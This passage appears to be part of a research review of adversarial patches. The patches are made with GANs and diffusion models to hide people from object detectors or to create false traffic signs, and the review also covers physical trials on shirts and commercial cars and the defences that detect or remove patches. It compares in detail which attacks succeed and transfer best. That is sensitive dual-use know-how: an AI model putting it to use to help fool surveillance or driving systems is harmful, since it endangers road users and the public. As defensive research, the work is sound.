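For the same reason, counting logos is safer than counting photographs. All nine logos fooled their own detector from at least two positions, and five did so from all six. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of logos that succeed extends down to about 66%. The trial shows that the attack can survive printing, but nine logos are too few to measure its success rate precisely.

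The only controls were the two ordinary logos, which no detector reported from any position. The trial also used still photographs, so it doesn't show how long a detector would keep reporting a false sign as a car drives past.

### One dog on a T-shirt

Hu and colleagues printed the dog patch built on YOLOv4-tiny on a T-shirt and ran the same detector on videos of the wearer. A second person stood beside the wearer in an ordinary shirt. Both were about two metres from the camera and moved one step back and forth and from side to side. The table gives the detector's recall for each person:

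| Place | Ordinary shirt | Dog shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 100% | 23.80% |
| Living room | 100% | 24.49% |
| Hallway | 100% | 38.46% |
| Balcony | 100% | 44.33% |
| Grass field | 100% | 43.14% |

Hu and colleagues summarise the indoor result as about 23.80%, but that figure is for the lab alone. The three indoor places average 28.9%.

These figures can't be compared with the patch's digital AP of 8.67, because recall here depends on a single threshold. They also don't mean the wearer would escape a surveillance system. If the detector finds the wearer in 24% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of it missing the wearer ten frames in a row is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real chance is probably higher, but an alarm that needs only one detection would still go off quickly.

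The second person's shirt shows that the detector worked normally in each place. Nobody wore a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the search. The trial also used only one patch, which appears to have been the strongest of three in the digital tests, so a typical dog patch might hide people less well.

### Why simulated distortions didn't help

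Hu and colleagues also tried distorting the patch at random during the search, as in the logo attack. They tested six kinds of distortion digitally, first separately and then together. The table gives AP for people:

| Distortion | Built without it, tested with it | Built with it, tested with it | Built with it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the patch's own plane | 13.42 | 10.16 | 15.11 |
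| Shifts | 30.15 | 31.63 | 10.77 |
| Creases | 12.77 | 15.03 | 8.65 |
| Rotation out of the plane | 26.25 | 27.77 | 10.40 |
| Partial covering | 34.92 | 37.25 | 15.85 |
| Blur | 12.92 | 15.07 | 13.18 |
| All six | 63.37 | 60.44 | 14.99 |

Building the patch with a distortion made it work better under that distortion in only one of six cases, rotation in the patch's own plane. In the other five, it made the patch slightly worse. These differences are all under four points, less than the standard deviation between dog patches from different starting vectors, so they could be due to chance.

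With all six distortions in the test, both patches did little better than an undistorted plain grey patch. The patch from the search with all six distortions still lowered AP to 14.99 when tested undistorted. So the poor results came from the distortions in the test, and including them in the search barely helped.

Hu and colleagues blame the generator's limited latent space. They also found that blur and partial covering often made the search unstable and the patches unrealistic, so they left both out of their other experiments.

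The generator may be only part of the problem. Woo and Lee adjusted pixels directly, without a generator, to hide cars from an aerial detector, and simulating weather during the search didn't reliably help them either. Some distortions remove information that no search can restore, such as when an arm covers half the patch. Running the same test on an unconstrained patch would show how much of the problem comes from the generator.

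### Measuring the gap in one scene

Measuring how much printing weakens a patch requires testing the same patch in the same scene, once on paper and once pasted into the image. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) did this in *Breaking the Illusion*, working indoors with a few household objects and a picture of a person. They made their main patch by direct optimisation, aiming to stop YOLOv3 from detecting anything in the scene.

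Size and angle had similar effects in both versions, although the digital patch was stronger. Both kept working when tilted up to about 40° around two axes but stopped working when turned more than 20° around the third.

The digital patch worked at every brightness, while the printed one lost its effect once the image became overexposed. Schack and colleagues then changed the colour of the room's light and trained a small network to reproduce the change digitally as closely as possible. In one such pair of images, mAP was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one. A simulation can therefore considerably overstate an attack's effect, even when researchers have tried to match it to the real scene.

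Digital tests can also rank designs differently from physical tests. Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. The strips worked best in digital tests, lowering the detector's objectness score by up to 85.51%. The roof patch worked better in the physical test, which Woo and Lee attribute to its more consistent visibility.

### More shirts and more frames

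*Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) tested a long-sleeved T-shirt covered in a repeated pattern, which was made with the guidance of a text prompt to fool YOLOv5. In footage from four places and in four postures, the wearer evaded detection in an average of 94.14% of frames, much higher than the dog shirt's equivalent of 56% to 76%.

The pattern covered far more of the body than a single dog picture, which may explain much of the difference, but the detectors and filming conditions also differed. The trial has 4,800 frames, 300 for each posture in each place, but they all show the same shirt design, and ten frames from one second of video are nearly identical. Having so many frames makes the rate for that shirt more precise, but it is little evidence of how well another pattern from the same method would work.

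In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) tested more designs. They printed T-shirts with nine patches made with a diffusion model and took 1,131 photographs with 20 participants, in places such as a canteen, a shopping centre and an underground station. Some photographs show groups of more than ten people. They conclude that the shirts evade YOLOv5s, but present the result as a graph over confidence thresholds rather than a single rate.

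The digital tests show why a trial like this needs an ordinary picture as a control. Against YOLOv5s, the attack succeeded 69.9% of the time with the optimised patch, 35.0% with what appears to be the original picture before optimisation, and 15.5% with plain grey. If the same holds in print, comparing an adversarial shirt only with a plain one would overstate the effect of optimisation, because the difference would come partly from wearing any picture at all.

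*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* covers a wider range of patches and conditions, with 30 types of patch, five light levels, three distances up to 9 m and many angles. But it has only 540 frames, little more than one for each combination of patch, light level and distance. These can show broad trends, such as attacks weakening as the light gets brighter, which fits the overexposure that Schack and colleagues observed. There are too few frames to learn much about any one patch at a particular distance.

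### False signs and moving cars

Ma and colleagues ran a much larger physical test of false signs than the logo trial. They printed pictures from their diffusion model as 60 cm posters and filmed them from 30 m away up to close range, at several angles and in three light conditions. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv5 reported the intended sign:

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h sign |
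|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The overall rate was 83.3%. Darkness weakened the false stop sign, especially at long range, whereas bright light weakened the printed patch in Schack and colleagues' room. So no one kind of light is always best or worst for a printed attack.

The effect of distance depended on the detector. In a test on a sunny day, YOLOv4 detected the false stop sign in every frame within 5 m but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 m. Faster R-CNN detected it in every frame at all distances.

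Range matters because a car needs time to react. In a driving simulator, the false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of earlier attacks never did. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to range, since the simulated car recognised their sign much earlier.

Ma and colleagues also drove two commercial cars past printed false signs, ten times for each arrangement, while an observer watched the car's display. The display showed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing, in 97% of runs. This is strong evidence that a printed, generated picture can fool a commercial system whose weights the attacker doesn't have. It is weaker evidence for the logo attack, because their method starts from the appearance of the target sign. The test measured only what the car displayed, not whether it would have braked.

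Other attacks have done less well on commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports a large test of existing academic attacks on commercial sign recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than expected. One likely cause, according to the study, is *spatial memorisation*, a common design in which the system remembers a sign it has detected at a given place.

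This memory helps attackers who create false signs and hinders those who hide real ones. Suppose the system remembers a sign after a single detection, and the car records ten independent frames as it approaches. A false sign that works in 47.8% of frames, as the stop sign did at night, would be detected at least once 99.8% of the time. An attack that hides a real sign in 95% of frames would keep it hidden in all ten only 60% of the time.

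## What changes when the generator is a diffusion model trained on almost everything?

The logo generator learned to draw one kind of image, and BigGAN learned a thousand fixed categories. Stable Diffusion, which many newer attacks use, learned from a huge collection of captioned web pictures that includes logos, dogs, people and traffic signs, and an attacker can prompt it for any of them. Patches made this way look more natural than GAN patches but hide people from undefended detectors only about as well. False signs seem to work much better when the generator has learned what the sign looks like.

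### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise. During training, software mixes each image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. When α_t is 0.25, the mixture is half the image plus 0.87 times the noise. The network learns to predict ε from the mixture. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes some, and repeats this for many steps.

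Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, then a decoder turns the result into pixels. The network also takes the text prompt as input at every step.

### Where an attacker can intervene

A diffusion model's starting noise is the closest equivalent to a GAN's latent vector. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, search this noise for pictures that hide people from detectors. They use a KL term like the one in the logo attack to keep the noise close to a standard normal distribution. But the noise has as many values as the compressed image, which is 64 × 64 × 20 = 81,920 in their model, compared with 120 in BigGAN's latent vector.

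A search this large needs gradients, because with the 110 trials per step that Lapid and colleagues used with BigGAN, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients would be about 0.04, no better than in their pixel searches.

An attacker can also start partway through the denoising process. In BadPatch, Wang and colleagues begin with a picture the attacker chooses and run the denoising backwards to find the half-noisy version that leads back to it. They then change that version within a fixed limit and denoise it again. Going all the way back to pure noise often lost the picture's subject, because small changes grew over the full 50 steps.

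Lin and colleagues instead add fresh noise to the current patch in each round, remove it using the prompt, and paste the result onto photographs of people. They then use the detector's response to update the patch. The results resembled earlier GAN patches when they added little noise, but when they added too much, the denoised picture barely depended on the patch, so the gradient vanished.

Sato and colleagues made false stop signs by changing only the prompt, which requires no gradients. Their dataset covers 15 kinds of object and lists seven generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. The weights of those two aren't public, so an outside attacker can't search their latent spaces with gradients.

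Other attacks change several things together. *AdvLogo* (2024) keeps the text fixed, represents the noisy image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and adjusts those waves. It can also adjust the numbers that represent an empty prompt. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes another method, which changes the latent at every step and alters the whole photograph instead of making a patch.

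### Why the gradients are expensive

A GAN produces an image in one pass, so backpropagation goes through the generator only once. BadPatch uses 25 denoising steps, and an exact gradient would require storing the network's intermediate values for all of them.

Lin and colleagues reduce the process to three steps, but they could still use only four photographs at a time against YOLOv3 and one against YOLOv4, compared with eight against the other detectors.

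BadPatch, *AdvLogo* and the false-sign attack of Ma and colleagues use an approximation. Each step's output depends on its input directly and also through the network's noise prediction. BadPatch ignores the second route, so each step just multiplies the gradient by a number. Over the whole run, these numbers combine into one:

gradient for the noisy latent ≈ (1/√α_t) × gradient for the finished latent

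If α_t is 0.25, the gradient doubles but its direction stays the same. The attacker therefore shifts the noisy latent in the direction they would shift the finished one, and denoising turns that shift into part of a picture. The approximation saves a lot of memory but doesn't account for how the denoising network will respond, so some steps may not lower the detector's score.

### A diffusion model trained only on cats

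Chen and colleagues trained their diffusion model on a narrow set of images, about 5,000 pictures of cats' faces. This helps separate the effect of using diffusion from that of broad training.

The table gives AP for people when the attacker builds and tests each patch on the same detector. All three studies used the INRIA photographs and treated the detector's original boxes as correct.

| Detector | GAN dog patch | Diffusion model trained on cats | Broadly trained diffusion model |
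|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 11.73 | 11.62 |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93 | 31.96 | 28.53 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02 | 13.76 | 8.31 |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63 | 19.34 | 14.47 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67 | 15.48 | 8.45 |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47 | – | 37.81 |

Chen and colleagues report 19.34 for YOLOv4 in one table and 26.34 in another. Depending on which figure is used, the cat patch beats the dog patch on two or three of the five detectors both were tested on, so using a diffusion model doesn't reliably make a patch stronger.

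The broadly trained model has the lowest AP in every row, but its broad training may not be the reason. Lin and colleagues used a different search from Chen and colleagues and report the best results available. On three of the six detectors, they beat the dog patch by under two points, which is less than the 4.44-point standard deviation among dog patches from different starting vectors.

Unusually, the detector labelled the cat patch as a cat in a physical trial. Chen and colleagues contrast this with GAN patches that looked like a Pomeranian to people but that detectors didn't recognise as a dog.

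### Are diffusion patches stronger on other detectors?

Lin and colleagues claim that their patches attack better than the GAN patch across detectors. Their own table gives only limited support for this. They tested every patch on nine detectors, and the averages are:

| Patch | Average AP |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 72.78 |
| Generated picture, no search | 66.21 |
| Diffusion patch built on YOLOv4 | 55.28 |
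| Diffusion patches built on seven other detectors | 38.88 to 45.16 |
| Diffusion patch built on YOLOv4-tiny | 38.35 |
| GAN dog patch built on YOLOv4-tiny | 36.99 |
| Diffusion patch built on all nine detectors | 32.35 |
| Unconstrained patch built on YOLOv2 | 19.86 |

Every diffusion patch built on a single detector has a higher average than the dog patch, which means it is weaker. Only the patch built on all nine detectors beats the dog patch, but that comparison isn't fair because its search used every detector in the test.

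The two patches built on YOLOv4-tiny are nearly equal. The diffusion patch has a lower AP than the dog patch on five of the nine detectors, but it does much worse on YOLOv4, where its AP is 68.89 and the dog patch's is 46.80. Without YOLOv4, the diffusion patch would average 34.5 and the dog patch 35.8.

A broader check is possible because Hu and colleagues published results for a dog patch built on each of six detectors. The next table leaves out the detector used to build each patch and averages AP over the other five:

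| Patch built on | GAN dog patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 40.7 | 41.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 50.7 | 39.8 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 39.8 | 45.6 |
| YOLOv4 | 53.4 | 58.8 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 40.2 | 40.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 44.9 |

The dog patch transfers better in four of the six cases. So the claim holds when the attacker has the target detector's weights, but it doesn't generally hold when the attacker relies on transfer.

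The diffusion patch built on YOLOv4 transfers worst of all. Memory limits may have contributed, since processing one photograph at a time makes the gradients noisier. But the dog patch built on YOLOv4 also transfers badly, so the detector may be part of the reason.

Lin and colleagues also test a picture generated without any search, a control that the original dog experiments lacked. This picture lowers average AP by less than seven points compared with random noise, and the search on YOLOv4-tiny lowers it by another 28.

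### One protocol for both kinds of generator

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of patch on 11 detectors, from YOLOv3 to YOLOv12 and including two transformers. The table gives success rates for patches built on YOLOv4-tiny, along with two controls:

| Patch | Success on YOLOv4-tiny | Average over 11 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| BadPatch's starting picture, no search | 36.9% | 26.7% |
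| Diffusion patch (Lin and colleagues) | 75.0% | 37.8% |
| GAN patch (Hu and colleagues) | 78.9% | 40.2% |
| BadPatch | 79.1% | 41.8% |
| T-SEA, an unconstrained attack designed for transfer | 56.8% | 45.3% |

The 2021 GAN patch falls between the two diffusion patches, and all three are within about four points of each other. BadPatch's small lead on YOLOv4-tiny depends on running the search twice. After one round, it succeeded 75.5% of the time, less often than the GAN patch. The second round also made the patch match its description less closely, lowering a CLIP similarity score from 77.6% to 69.4%.

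The choice of detector made a bigger difference. Of the 11 BadPatch patches, the one built on DETR had the highest average success rate (50.9%) and the one built on RT-DETR had the lowest (36.1%). Both detectors are transformers, which helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about how well patches built on transformers transfer.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, an independent benchmark that uses the same placement rules for every attack, also finds little difference between the two kinds of generator. Without any defence, AP for people was 73.48 with the GAN method, 71.23 with Lin and colleagues' diffusion method, and 33.89 with the unconstrained patch. Both natural-looking methods do far worse here than in their original papers. Different detectors and ways of measuring AP could explain much of that decline, but they wouldn't explain the gap of nearly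 40 points between these methods and the unconstrained patch in the same test.

### False signs from a generator that has learned the sign

When the aim is to create a false sign, knowledge of the target class has an obvious use. Ma and colleagues compared their diffusion attack with two earlier methods, one that changes only the prompt and one that adjusts pixels. They pasted the pictures into 1,000 scenes at random sizes and angles, and counted how often eight detectors reported a stop sign:

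| Attack | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | DETR | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no "STOP" in the picture | 1.8% | 8.3% | 36.5% | 11.9% | 15.3% |
| Prompt only, "STOP" in the picture | 31.0% | 39.9% | 71.7% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Pixel adjustment, built on YOLOv3 | 98.6% | 0.5% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 17.0% |
| Diffusion with a search, built on YOLOv5 | 92.8% | 82.2% | 99.9% | 42.0% | 82.7% |

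The prompt was the same with and without the search, so the rise from 15.3% to 82.7% comes mainly from the search and the changes that support it. The 15.3% from the prompt alone is far below the 88% that Sato and colleagues reported for pictures with altered wording, but their prompts kept the other features of a stop sign.

The pixel-adjusted picture works almost perfectly on YOLOv3 but rarely on the other detectors, while the diffusion picture works on most of them. This is the reverse of the hiding results, where the unconstrained patch transferred better than the generated ones.

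One plausible explanation is that a generator that has learned what real stop signs look like can reproduce features that most stop-sign detectors rely on, whereas adjusting pixels can exploit a weakness specific to one detector. Hiding a person requires suppressing evidence already in the photograph, so what a generator has learned about people may be less useful. The success on many detectors fits this explanation, as does the earlier result that a Tesla detected 73% of printed prompt-only attacks as stop signs, but neither tests it directly.

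The same features can make the picture recognisable to people. In their user study, 68% of participants took the prompt-only pictures for real signs, compared with 21% for the pictures from Ma and colleagues' own attack.

### What "different domain" means for a broad generator

When a generator is trained on almost everything, its training images include most of the classes that detectors recognise, so it can't be unmatched in the original sense. The attacker instead creates the mismatch by prompting for a different subject.

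In the one comparison that kept the detector fixed, the requested subject made little difference to hiding attacks. The car and dog patches that Lin and colleagues built on YOLOv4-tiny differed by less than one point of AP. With only one patch per subject, that gap is too small to show that either works better.

They also made a patch that shows a princess. It lowered YOLOv4's AP to 24.47, so a picture of a person can help hide a person. Their main patch for the same detector lowered it further, to 14.47. The princess patch may do worse because the search also has to stop the detector from finding the printed figure, but a poor starting point could explain the gap too.

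For false-positive attacks, broad training conflicts with the definition that Kotuliak and colleagues proposed. They require a generator that never produces the detector's classes, but Stable Diffusion will draw a stop sign when prompted. The generator's domain therefore can't guarantee that a picture isn't a sign, so people have to judge each picture.

Gaps in what the generator has learned still matter. The attack by Ma and colleagues did much worse with a Chinese speed-limit sign than with a stop sign, but they also switched from a detector trained on COCO to one trained on Chinese signs, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the generator. Starting from a picture of the real speed-limit sign made up for most of the difference, which is better evidence because the picture supplied knowledge the generator lacked.

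A broad generator makes it easier to study the effect of the subject, because researchers can change the prompt and leave the weights, image size and search method alone. The effect of the training images is no easier to study. Lin and colleagues also ran their attack with Waifu Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on anime pictures, and concluded that the method works across different models. But further training on anime doesn't reliably erase what a model learned from photographs, so their test can't show how well a generator would hide people if it had never been trained on pictures of them.

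## Which defences work against generated objects?

None of the defences discussed here stops these attacks reliably, but several weaken them. A system can counter false signs by rejecting pictures unlike its training data. It can also find and erase a patch meant to hide an object, or its developers can train the detector on patched pictures. Certified defences prove that certain patches can't hide an object.

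### Rejecting unfamiliar pictures

Hu and Pang used generated faces to fool classifiers of objects and traffic signs. They also tested three defences: ODIN, outlier exposure and ATOM. Each defence scores how familiar an image looks and rejects it if the score is below a threshold.

ODIN works with an existing classifier and needs no retraining:

1. The classifier finds the most likely class for the image.
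2. Software changes each pixel very slightly to raise the classifier's confidence in that class. This is meant to help familiar images more than unfamiliar ones.
3. It divides the classifier's raw scores by a large number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities.
4. It rejects the image if the highest probability is below the threshold.

With raw scores s, step 3 gives class k the probability

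p(k) = exp(s(k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(j)/T)

Suppose two images have raw scores of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) for three classes. Without the temperature, both get a top probability above 99.99%, so a threshold can hardly separate them. With T = 1,000, the value Hu and Pang used, the top probabilities are 33.56% and 33.78%. These are 0.22 and 0.45 points above the minimum of 33.33%, so the second image now counts as about twice as familiar as the first.

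Outlier exposure retrains the classifier with a second set of images that belong to none of its classes. Hu and Pang used ImageNet for this. In the usual version for classifiers, the loss has an extra term for each of these outliers:

−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k)

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, this term is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets a probability of 0.10. If one class gets 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, it rises to 4.15. The classifier therefore learns to be unsure about outliers, and a low top probability becomes a sign of an unfamiliar image.

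ATOM gives the classifier an extra class for unfamiliar images. During training, it picks the outliers that the classifier is most likely to mistake for familiar images. It also adds faint noise designed to cause errors and trains the classifier on the results.

### Generated faces against the three defences

An attack succeeded in these tests only if the image passed the defence and also got the label the attacker had chosen. Each range in the table covers two classifiers and two generators, one of human faces and one of cartoon faces:

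| Defence | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | Traffic signs, white-box | Traffic signs, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83–97% | 97–100% | 62–92% |
| ODIN | 86–96% | 40–59% | 69–94% | 9.5–37% |
| Outlier exposure | 13–56% | 35–75% | 23–73% | 1.2–7.4% |
| ATOM | 56–86% | 11–34% | 55–63% | 0.2–2.6% |

All three defences helped most against black-box attacks on the sign classifiers. Against an attacker with the classifier's weights, they often failed.

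Their performance on ordinary unfamiliar images is a poor predictor of this. ATOM wrongly accepted fewer than 0.1% of such images, and outlier exposure fewer than 0.3%. An attacker, however, searches for one of the rare images that the defence accepts, rather than submitting ordinary ones.

Success rates also vary widely between classes. Black-box attacks using human faces succeeded 7.4% of the time on average against one sign classifier trained with outlier exposure, but seven of the ten searches succeeded for the easiest sign. An attacker who doesn't mind which false sign appears can choose the easiest one.

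Some of the white-box success rates are probably too low. With outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, cartoon faces succeeded more often in the black-box test than in the white-box test (63% against 13% on one classifier, and 75% against 41% on the other). An attacker with the weights could also run the black-box search, so the white-box search must have missed some attacks that work.

Hu and Pang confirmed this by trying other versions of their attack on one CIFAR-10 classifier. A different optimisation method raised the attack's success rate from 86% to 99% against ATOM, and from 27% to 49% against outlier exposure. When they varied the loss instead, success against ATOM ranged from 16% to 93%, so ATOM would have looked like a strong defence if they had tried only the least effective loss.

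### The cost of rejecting real signs

Hu and Pang set each defence's threshold to accept 95% of genuine inputs, as is usual. If a car passes one adversarial logo for every 10,000 real signs, a defence at this setting rejects about 500 real signs and stops at most one logo. A lower threshold would reject fewer real signs but let more adversarial logos through.

The classifier would have mislabelled some of the rejected images anyway, so accuracy fell by less than five points in most cases. If an image counts as correct only when the defence accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly, accuracy fell by about 3 points with ODIN and outlier exposure and by 4 to 5 points with ATOM.

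These results are for classifiers. A detector's ordinary training already resembles outlier exposure, because the detector learns to give low confidence to anything without a label. Even so, most logo searches succeeded against two of the three sign detectors. Training on more background pictures may therefore not be enough unless developers choose difficult ones, as ATOM does.

### A false person in an empty scene

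Methods that erase patches can also remove false objects. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes a test in which a patch made detectors report a person in pictures without people. AP here measures how well the detector finds the false person, so a lower AP means a better defence.

Without a defence, AP was 35.43 on YOLOv2, the detector used to build the patch, and between 1.78 and 23.36 on five others. Two defences, NutNet and PAD, reduced AP to zero on all six detectors. A third, NAPGuard, left it at about 1 or less. Lin, Zhao and colleagues designed NutNet to counter both false objects and hiding patches (*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, 2024).

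Other defences helped little or made detection worse. Ad-YOLO, which adds a "patch" class to a person detector, left AP on YOLOv2 at 35.13 because it often classified the patch as a person. Segment and Complete raised AP on the SSD detector from 2.99 to 7.01.

The test used a single patch, which didn't come from an image generator. A generated logo might be harder to find, and a system that erases parts of a street scene also has to avoid erasing real signs.

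### How a defence finds a patch

Methods that remove patches meant to hide objects from a detector mark the suspected patch pixels, fill them in, and pass the picture to the detector. They differ mainly in how they locate the patch. The choice of fill matters little. In the benchmark, black worked slightly better than grey, and reconstructing the missing area gave mixed results.

The table describes nine defences and how much each one lowers AP for people in pictures without a patch. With no defence, average AP on these pictures is 92.70.

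| Defence | What it looks for | AP lost without a patch | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | Areas like the patches in its training data | 0.00 | 0.04 s |
| Ad-YOLO | Objects of an added "patch" class | 0.01 | 0.06 s |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a separate detector | 0.02 | 0.46 s |
| PAD | Areas that seem unrelated to their surroundings | 1.29 | 32 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the network | 1.71 | 0.42 s |
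| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean pictures reconstructs badly | 3.29 | 0.07 s |
| Jedi | Areas with high entropy | 4.84 | 3.4 s |
| LGS | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 6.06 | 0.83 s |
| DIFFender | Areas that a text-guided diffusion model identifies as patches | 6.15 | 12 s |

PAD and DIFFender are far too slow for a car or a live camera. The three methods that barely affect detection on clean pictures were all trained on example patches. That training makes false alarms rare, but it can make the methods miss patches that don't resemble the examples.

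Jedi shows why a natural-looking patch might escape a search for noise. Entropy measures how evenly the pixels in an area are spread over the possible values:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of pixels with value v. An area of one colour has an entropy of 0 bits. If four brightness levels are equally common, it has 2 bits, and if all 256 levels are equally common, it has 8. Random noise is close to the maximum, while a picture of a dog, with its smooth background and patches of similar fur, has about as much entropy as many other things in a photograph. A threshold low enough to catch the dog would also catch leaves, gravel and patterned shirts.

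LGS has the same problem because it relies on sharp edges, and generated patches are smoother than noise. Most of these attacks also include a term that makes the patches even smoother.

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that natural-looking patches resemble their surroundings in fine detail more than unconstrained patches do. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* disputes this, having measured little difference in fine detail between the two kinds. Unconstrained patches may be less noisy than they look, since attackers smooth those too.

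### Results on noisy, GAN and diffusion patches

The benchmark tested six of the defences on separate attacks. The table gives AP for people, with two kinds of patch that don't need to look natural and two that do:

| Defence | Unconstrained patch (Thys and colleagues) | T-SEA | GAN patch (Hu and colleagues) | Diffusion patch (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89 | 36.57 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
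| Segment and Complete | 52.37 | 48.79 | 73.47 | 71.42 |
| Ad-YOLO | 57.34 | 56.30 | 75.48 | 72.16 |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 | 79.21 | 81.26 | 74.01 |
| PAD | 68.36 | 73.55 | 83.15 | 84.59 |
| DIFFender | 51.59 | 47.58 | 67.51 | 72.08 |
| NutNet | 72.32 | 68.03 | 80.50 | 81.32 |

Every defence raises AP far more for the unconstrained patch than for the GAN patch. PAD, for example, raises it by 34 points for one and 10 for the other. But the GAN patch did less damage to begin with, so there was less to repair. If the clean AP of 92.70 is the most a defence could restore, we can compare the share of the damage that each one repaired:

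| Defence | Unconstrained patch | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 31% | 0% | 1% |
| NAPGuard | 69% | 40% | 13% |
| PAD | 59% | 50% | 62% |
| NutNet | 65% | 37% | 47% |

On this measure, PAD works about as well on natural-looking patches as on the unconstrained one, and NutNet does somewhat worse on them. Segment and Complete and NAPGuard, which were trained on example patches, lose much more of their effectiveness. DIFFender makes the GAN patch more effective, lowering AP by six points.

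An attacker would usually still choose the unconstrained patch against a defended detector, because it hides people better than either natural-looking patch in every row of the table but one. The exception is NAPGuard, where the diffusion patch leads by only 0.35 points.

By contrast, the dog patch was the stronger attack when Lin and colleagues tested Segment and Complete on YOLOv2, but even without the defence it hid people far better than the benchmark's GAN patches do. Looking natural helps a patch get past a defence, but that is useful only if the patch also works well against the detector.

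### What removal can't restore

Filling an adversarial patch with black turns it into a plain one, but the detector still has to recognise what remains of the object. This is reasonable for people, since plain patches on clothing left most of the AP intact in earlier tests. It would help much less with most other objects, such as dogs, because plain grey patches already disrupt their detection badly.

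A defence can also erase something other than the patch. Jing and colleagues (2024) report that their method, PAD, clearly improved on earlier defences in digital and physical tests, including with naturalistic patches. In the benchmark's physical test, many other defences did better than PAD because it often mistook people for patches. LGS and NAPGuard removed printed patches effectively in the same test.

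*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes similar errors on street scenes, where PAD sometimes marked the buildings behind pedestrians. NAPGuard's AP for finding patches was 99.46 on the INRIA photographs but between 42.92 and 58.15 on four other collections. It often missed the patch or drew a box that was too small, particularly when the objects were small.

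Bad weather or a poor camera could add to these problems. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that networks perform significantly worse when a picture contains both a patch and natural noise.

### Does training on one generator protect against another?

NAPGuard provides the most direct test. It is a version of YOLOv5 with a single class, "patch". During training, it processes each picture x along with a sharpened copy, x − ∇²x, where ∇²x is the sum of the values of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times its own value. If a pixel has a value of 100 and its neighbours are all 90, ∇²x is −40 and the sharpened pixel becomes 140.

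Sharpening adds fine detail to the whole picture, so the patch stands out less from its surroundings. The training loss penalises the network if it extracts different features from the two copies or misses the patch in either. The network therefore has to learn features of the patch that don't depend on how much it stands out. In use, NAPGuard also blurs areas rich in coarse detail before looking for patches, but this step adds less than half a point of AP on average.

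According to the supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024), its training set contained T-SEA patches built on five detectors and two GAN patches of dogs. It had no diffusion patches. The table gives AP for locating the patch, and "plain patch detector" means YOLOv5 trained on the same pictures without the sharpening or the blurring:

| Patches in the test | In the training set? | Ad-YOLO | Plain patch detector | NAPGuard |
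|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 5 of 6 | 94.79 | 99.42 | 98.37 |
| Unconstrained (Thys and colleagues) | No | 47.69 | 87.83 | 96.95 |
| GAN (Hu and colleagues) | 2 of 9 | 34.04 | 68.00 | 88.27 |
| Diffusion (Lin and colleagues) | No | 40.51 | 54.48 | 98.66 |
| LAP, an attack with flowers and cartoon creatures | No | 17.74 | 36.23 | 86.07 |

The plain patch detector recognises T-SEA patches almost perfectly but misses many kinds that it never saw in training. NAPGuard does far better on these, and finds diffusion patches more reliably than GAN patches, the only kind it was trained on.

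The subject of the picture seems to matter as much as the generator. NAPGuard's AP was 98.94 for a GAN patch of a bulbul but 68.17 for one of a penguin, although it had been trained on dog patches from the same attack. Its AP was above 98 for all three diffusion patches, which show a dog, a princess and an anime character. Most subjects have only one patch, so it is hard to say what made the penguin difficult.

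How well the defence works also depends on the network it is built on. When Wu, Wang and colleagues built theirs on YOLOv3-tiny, a much smaller detector, its AP for diffusion patches was only 32.38, compared with 27.47 for a plain patch detector.

The benchmark's results were much less encouraging, even though it used a NAPGuard model trained on the same dataset. It measured overlap as the area shared by the marked pixels and the true patch, divided by the total area they cover together. The overlap was 77% for T-SEA patches, 35% for diffusion patches and 11% for GAN patches. The GAN patches use the dog design that was in NAPGuard's training data.

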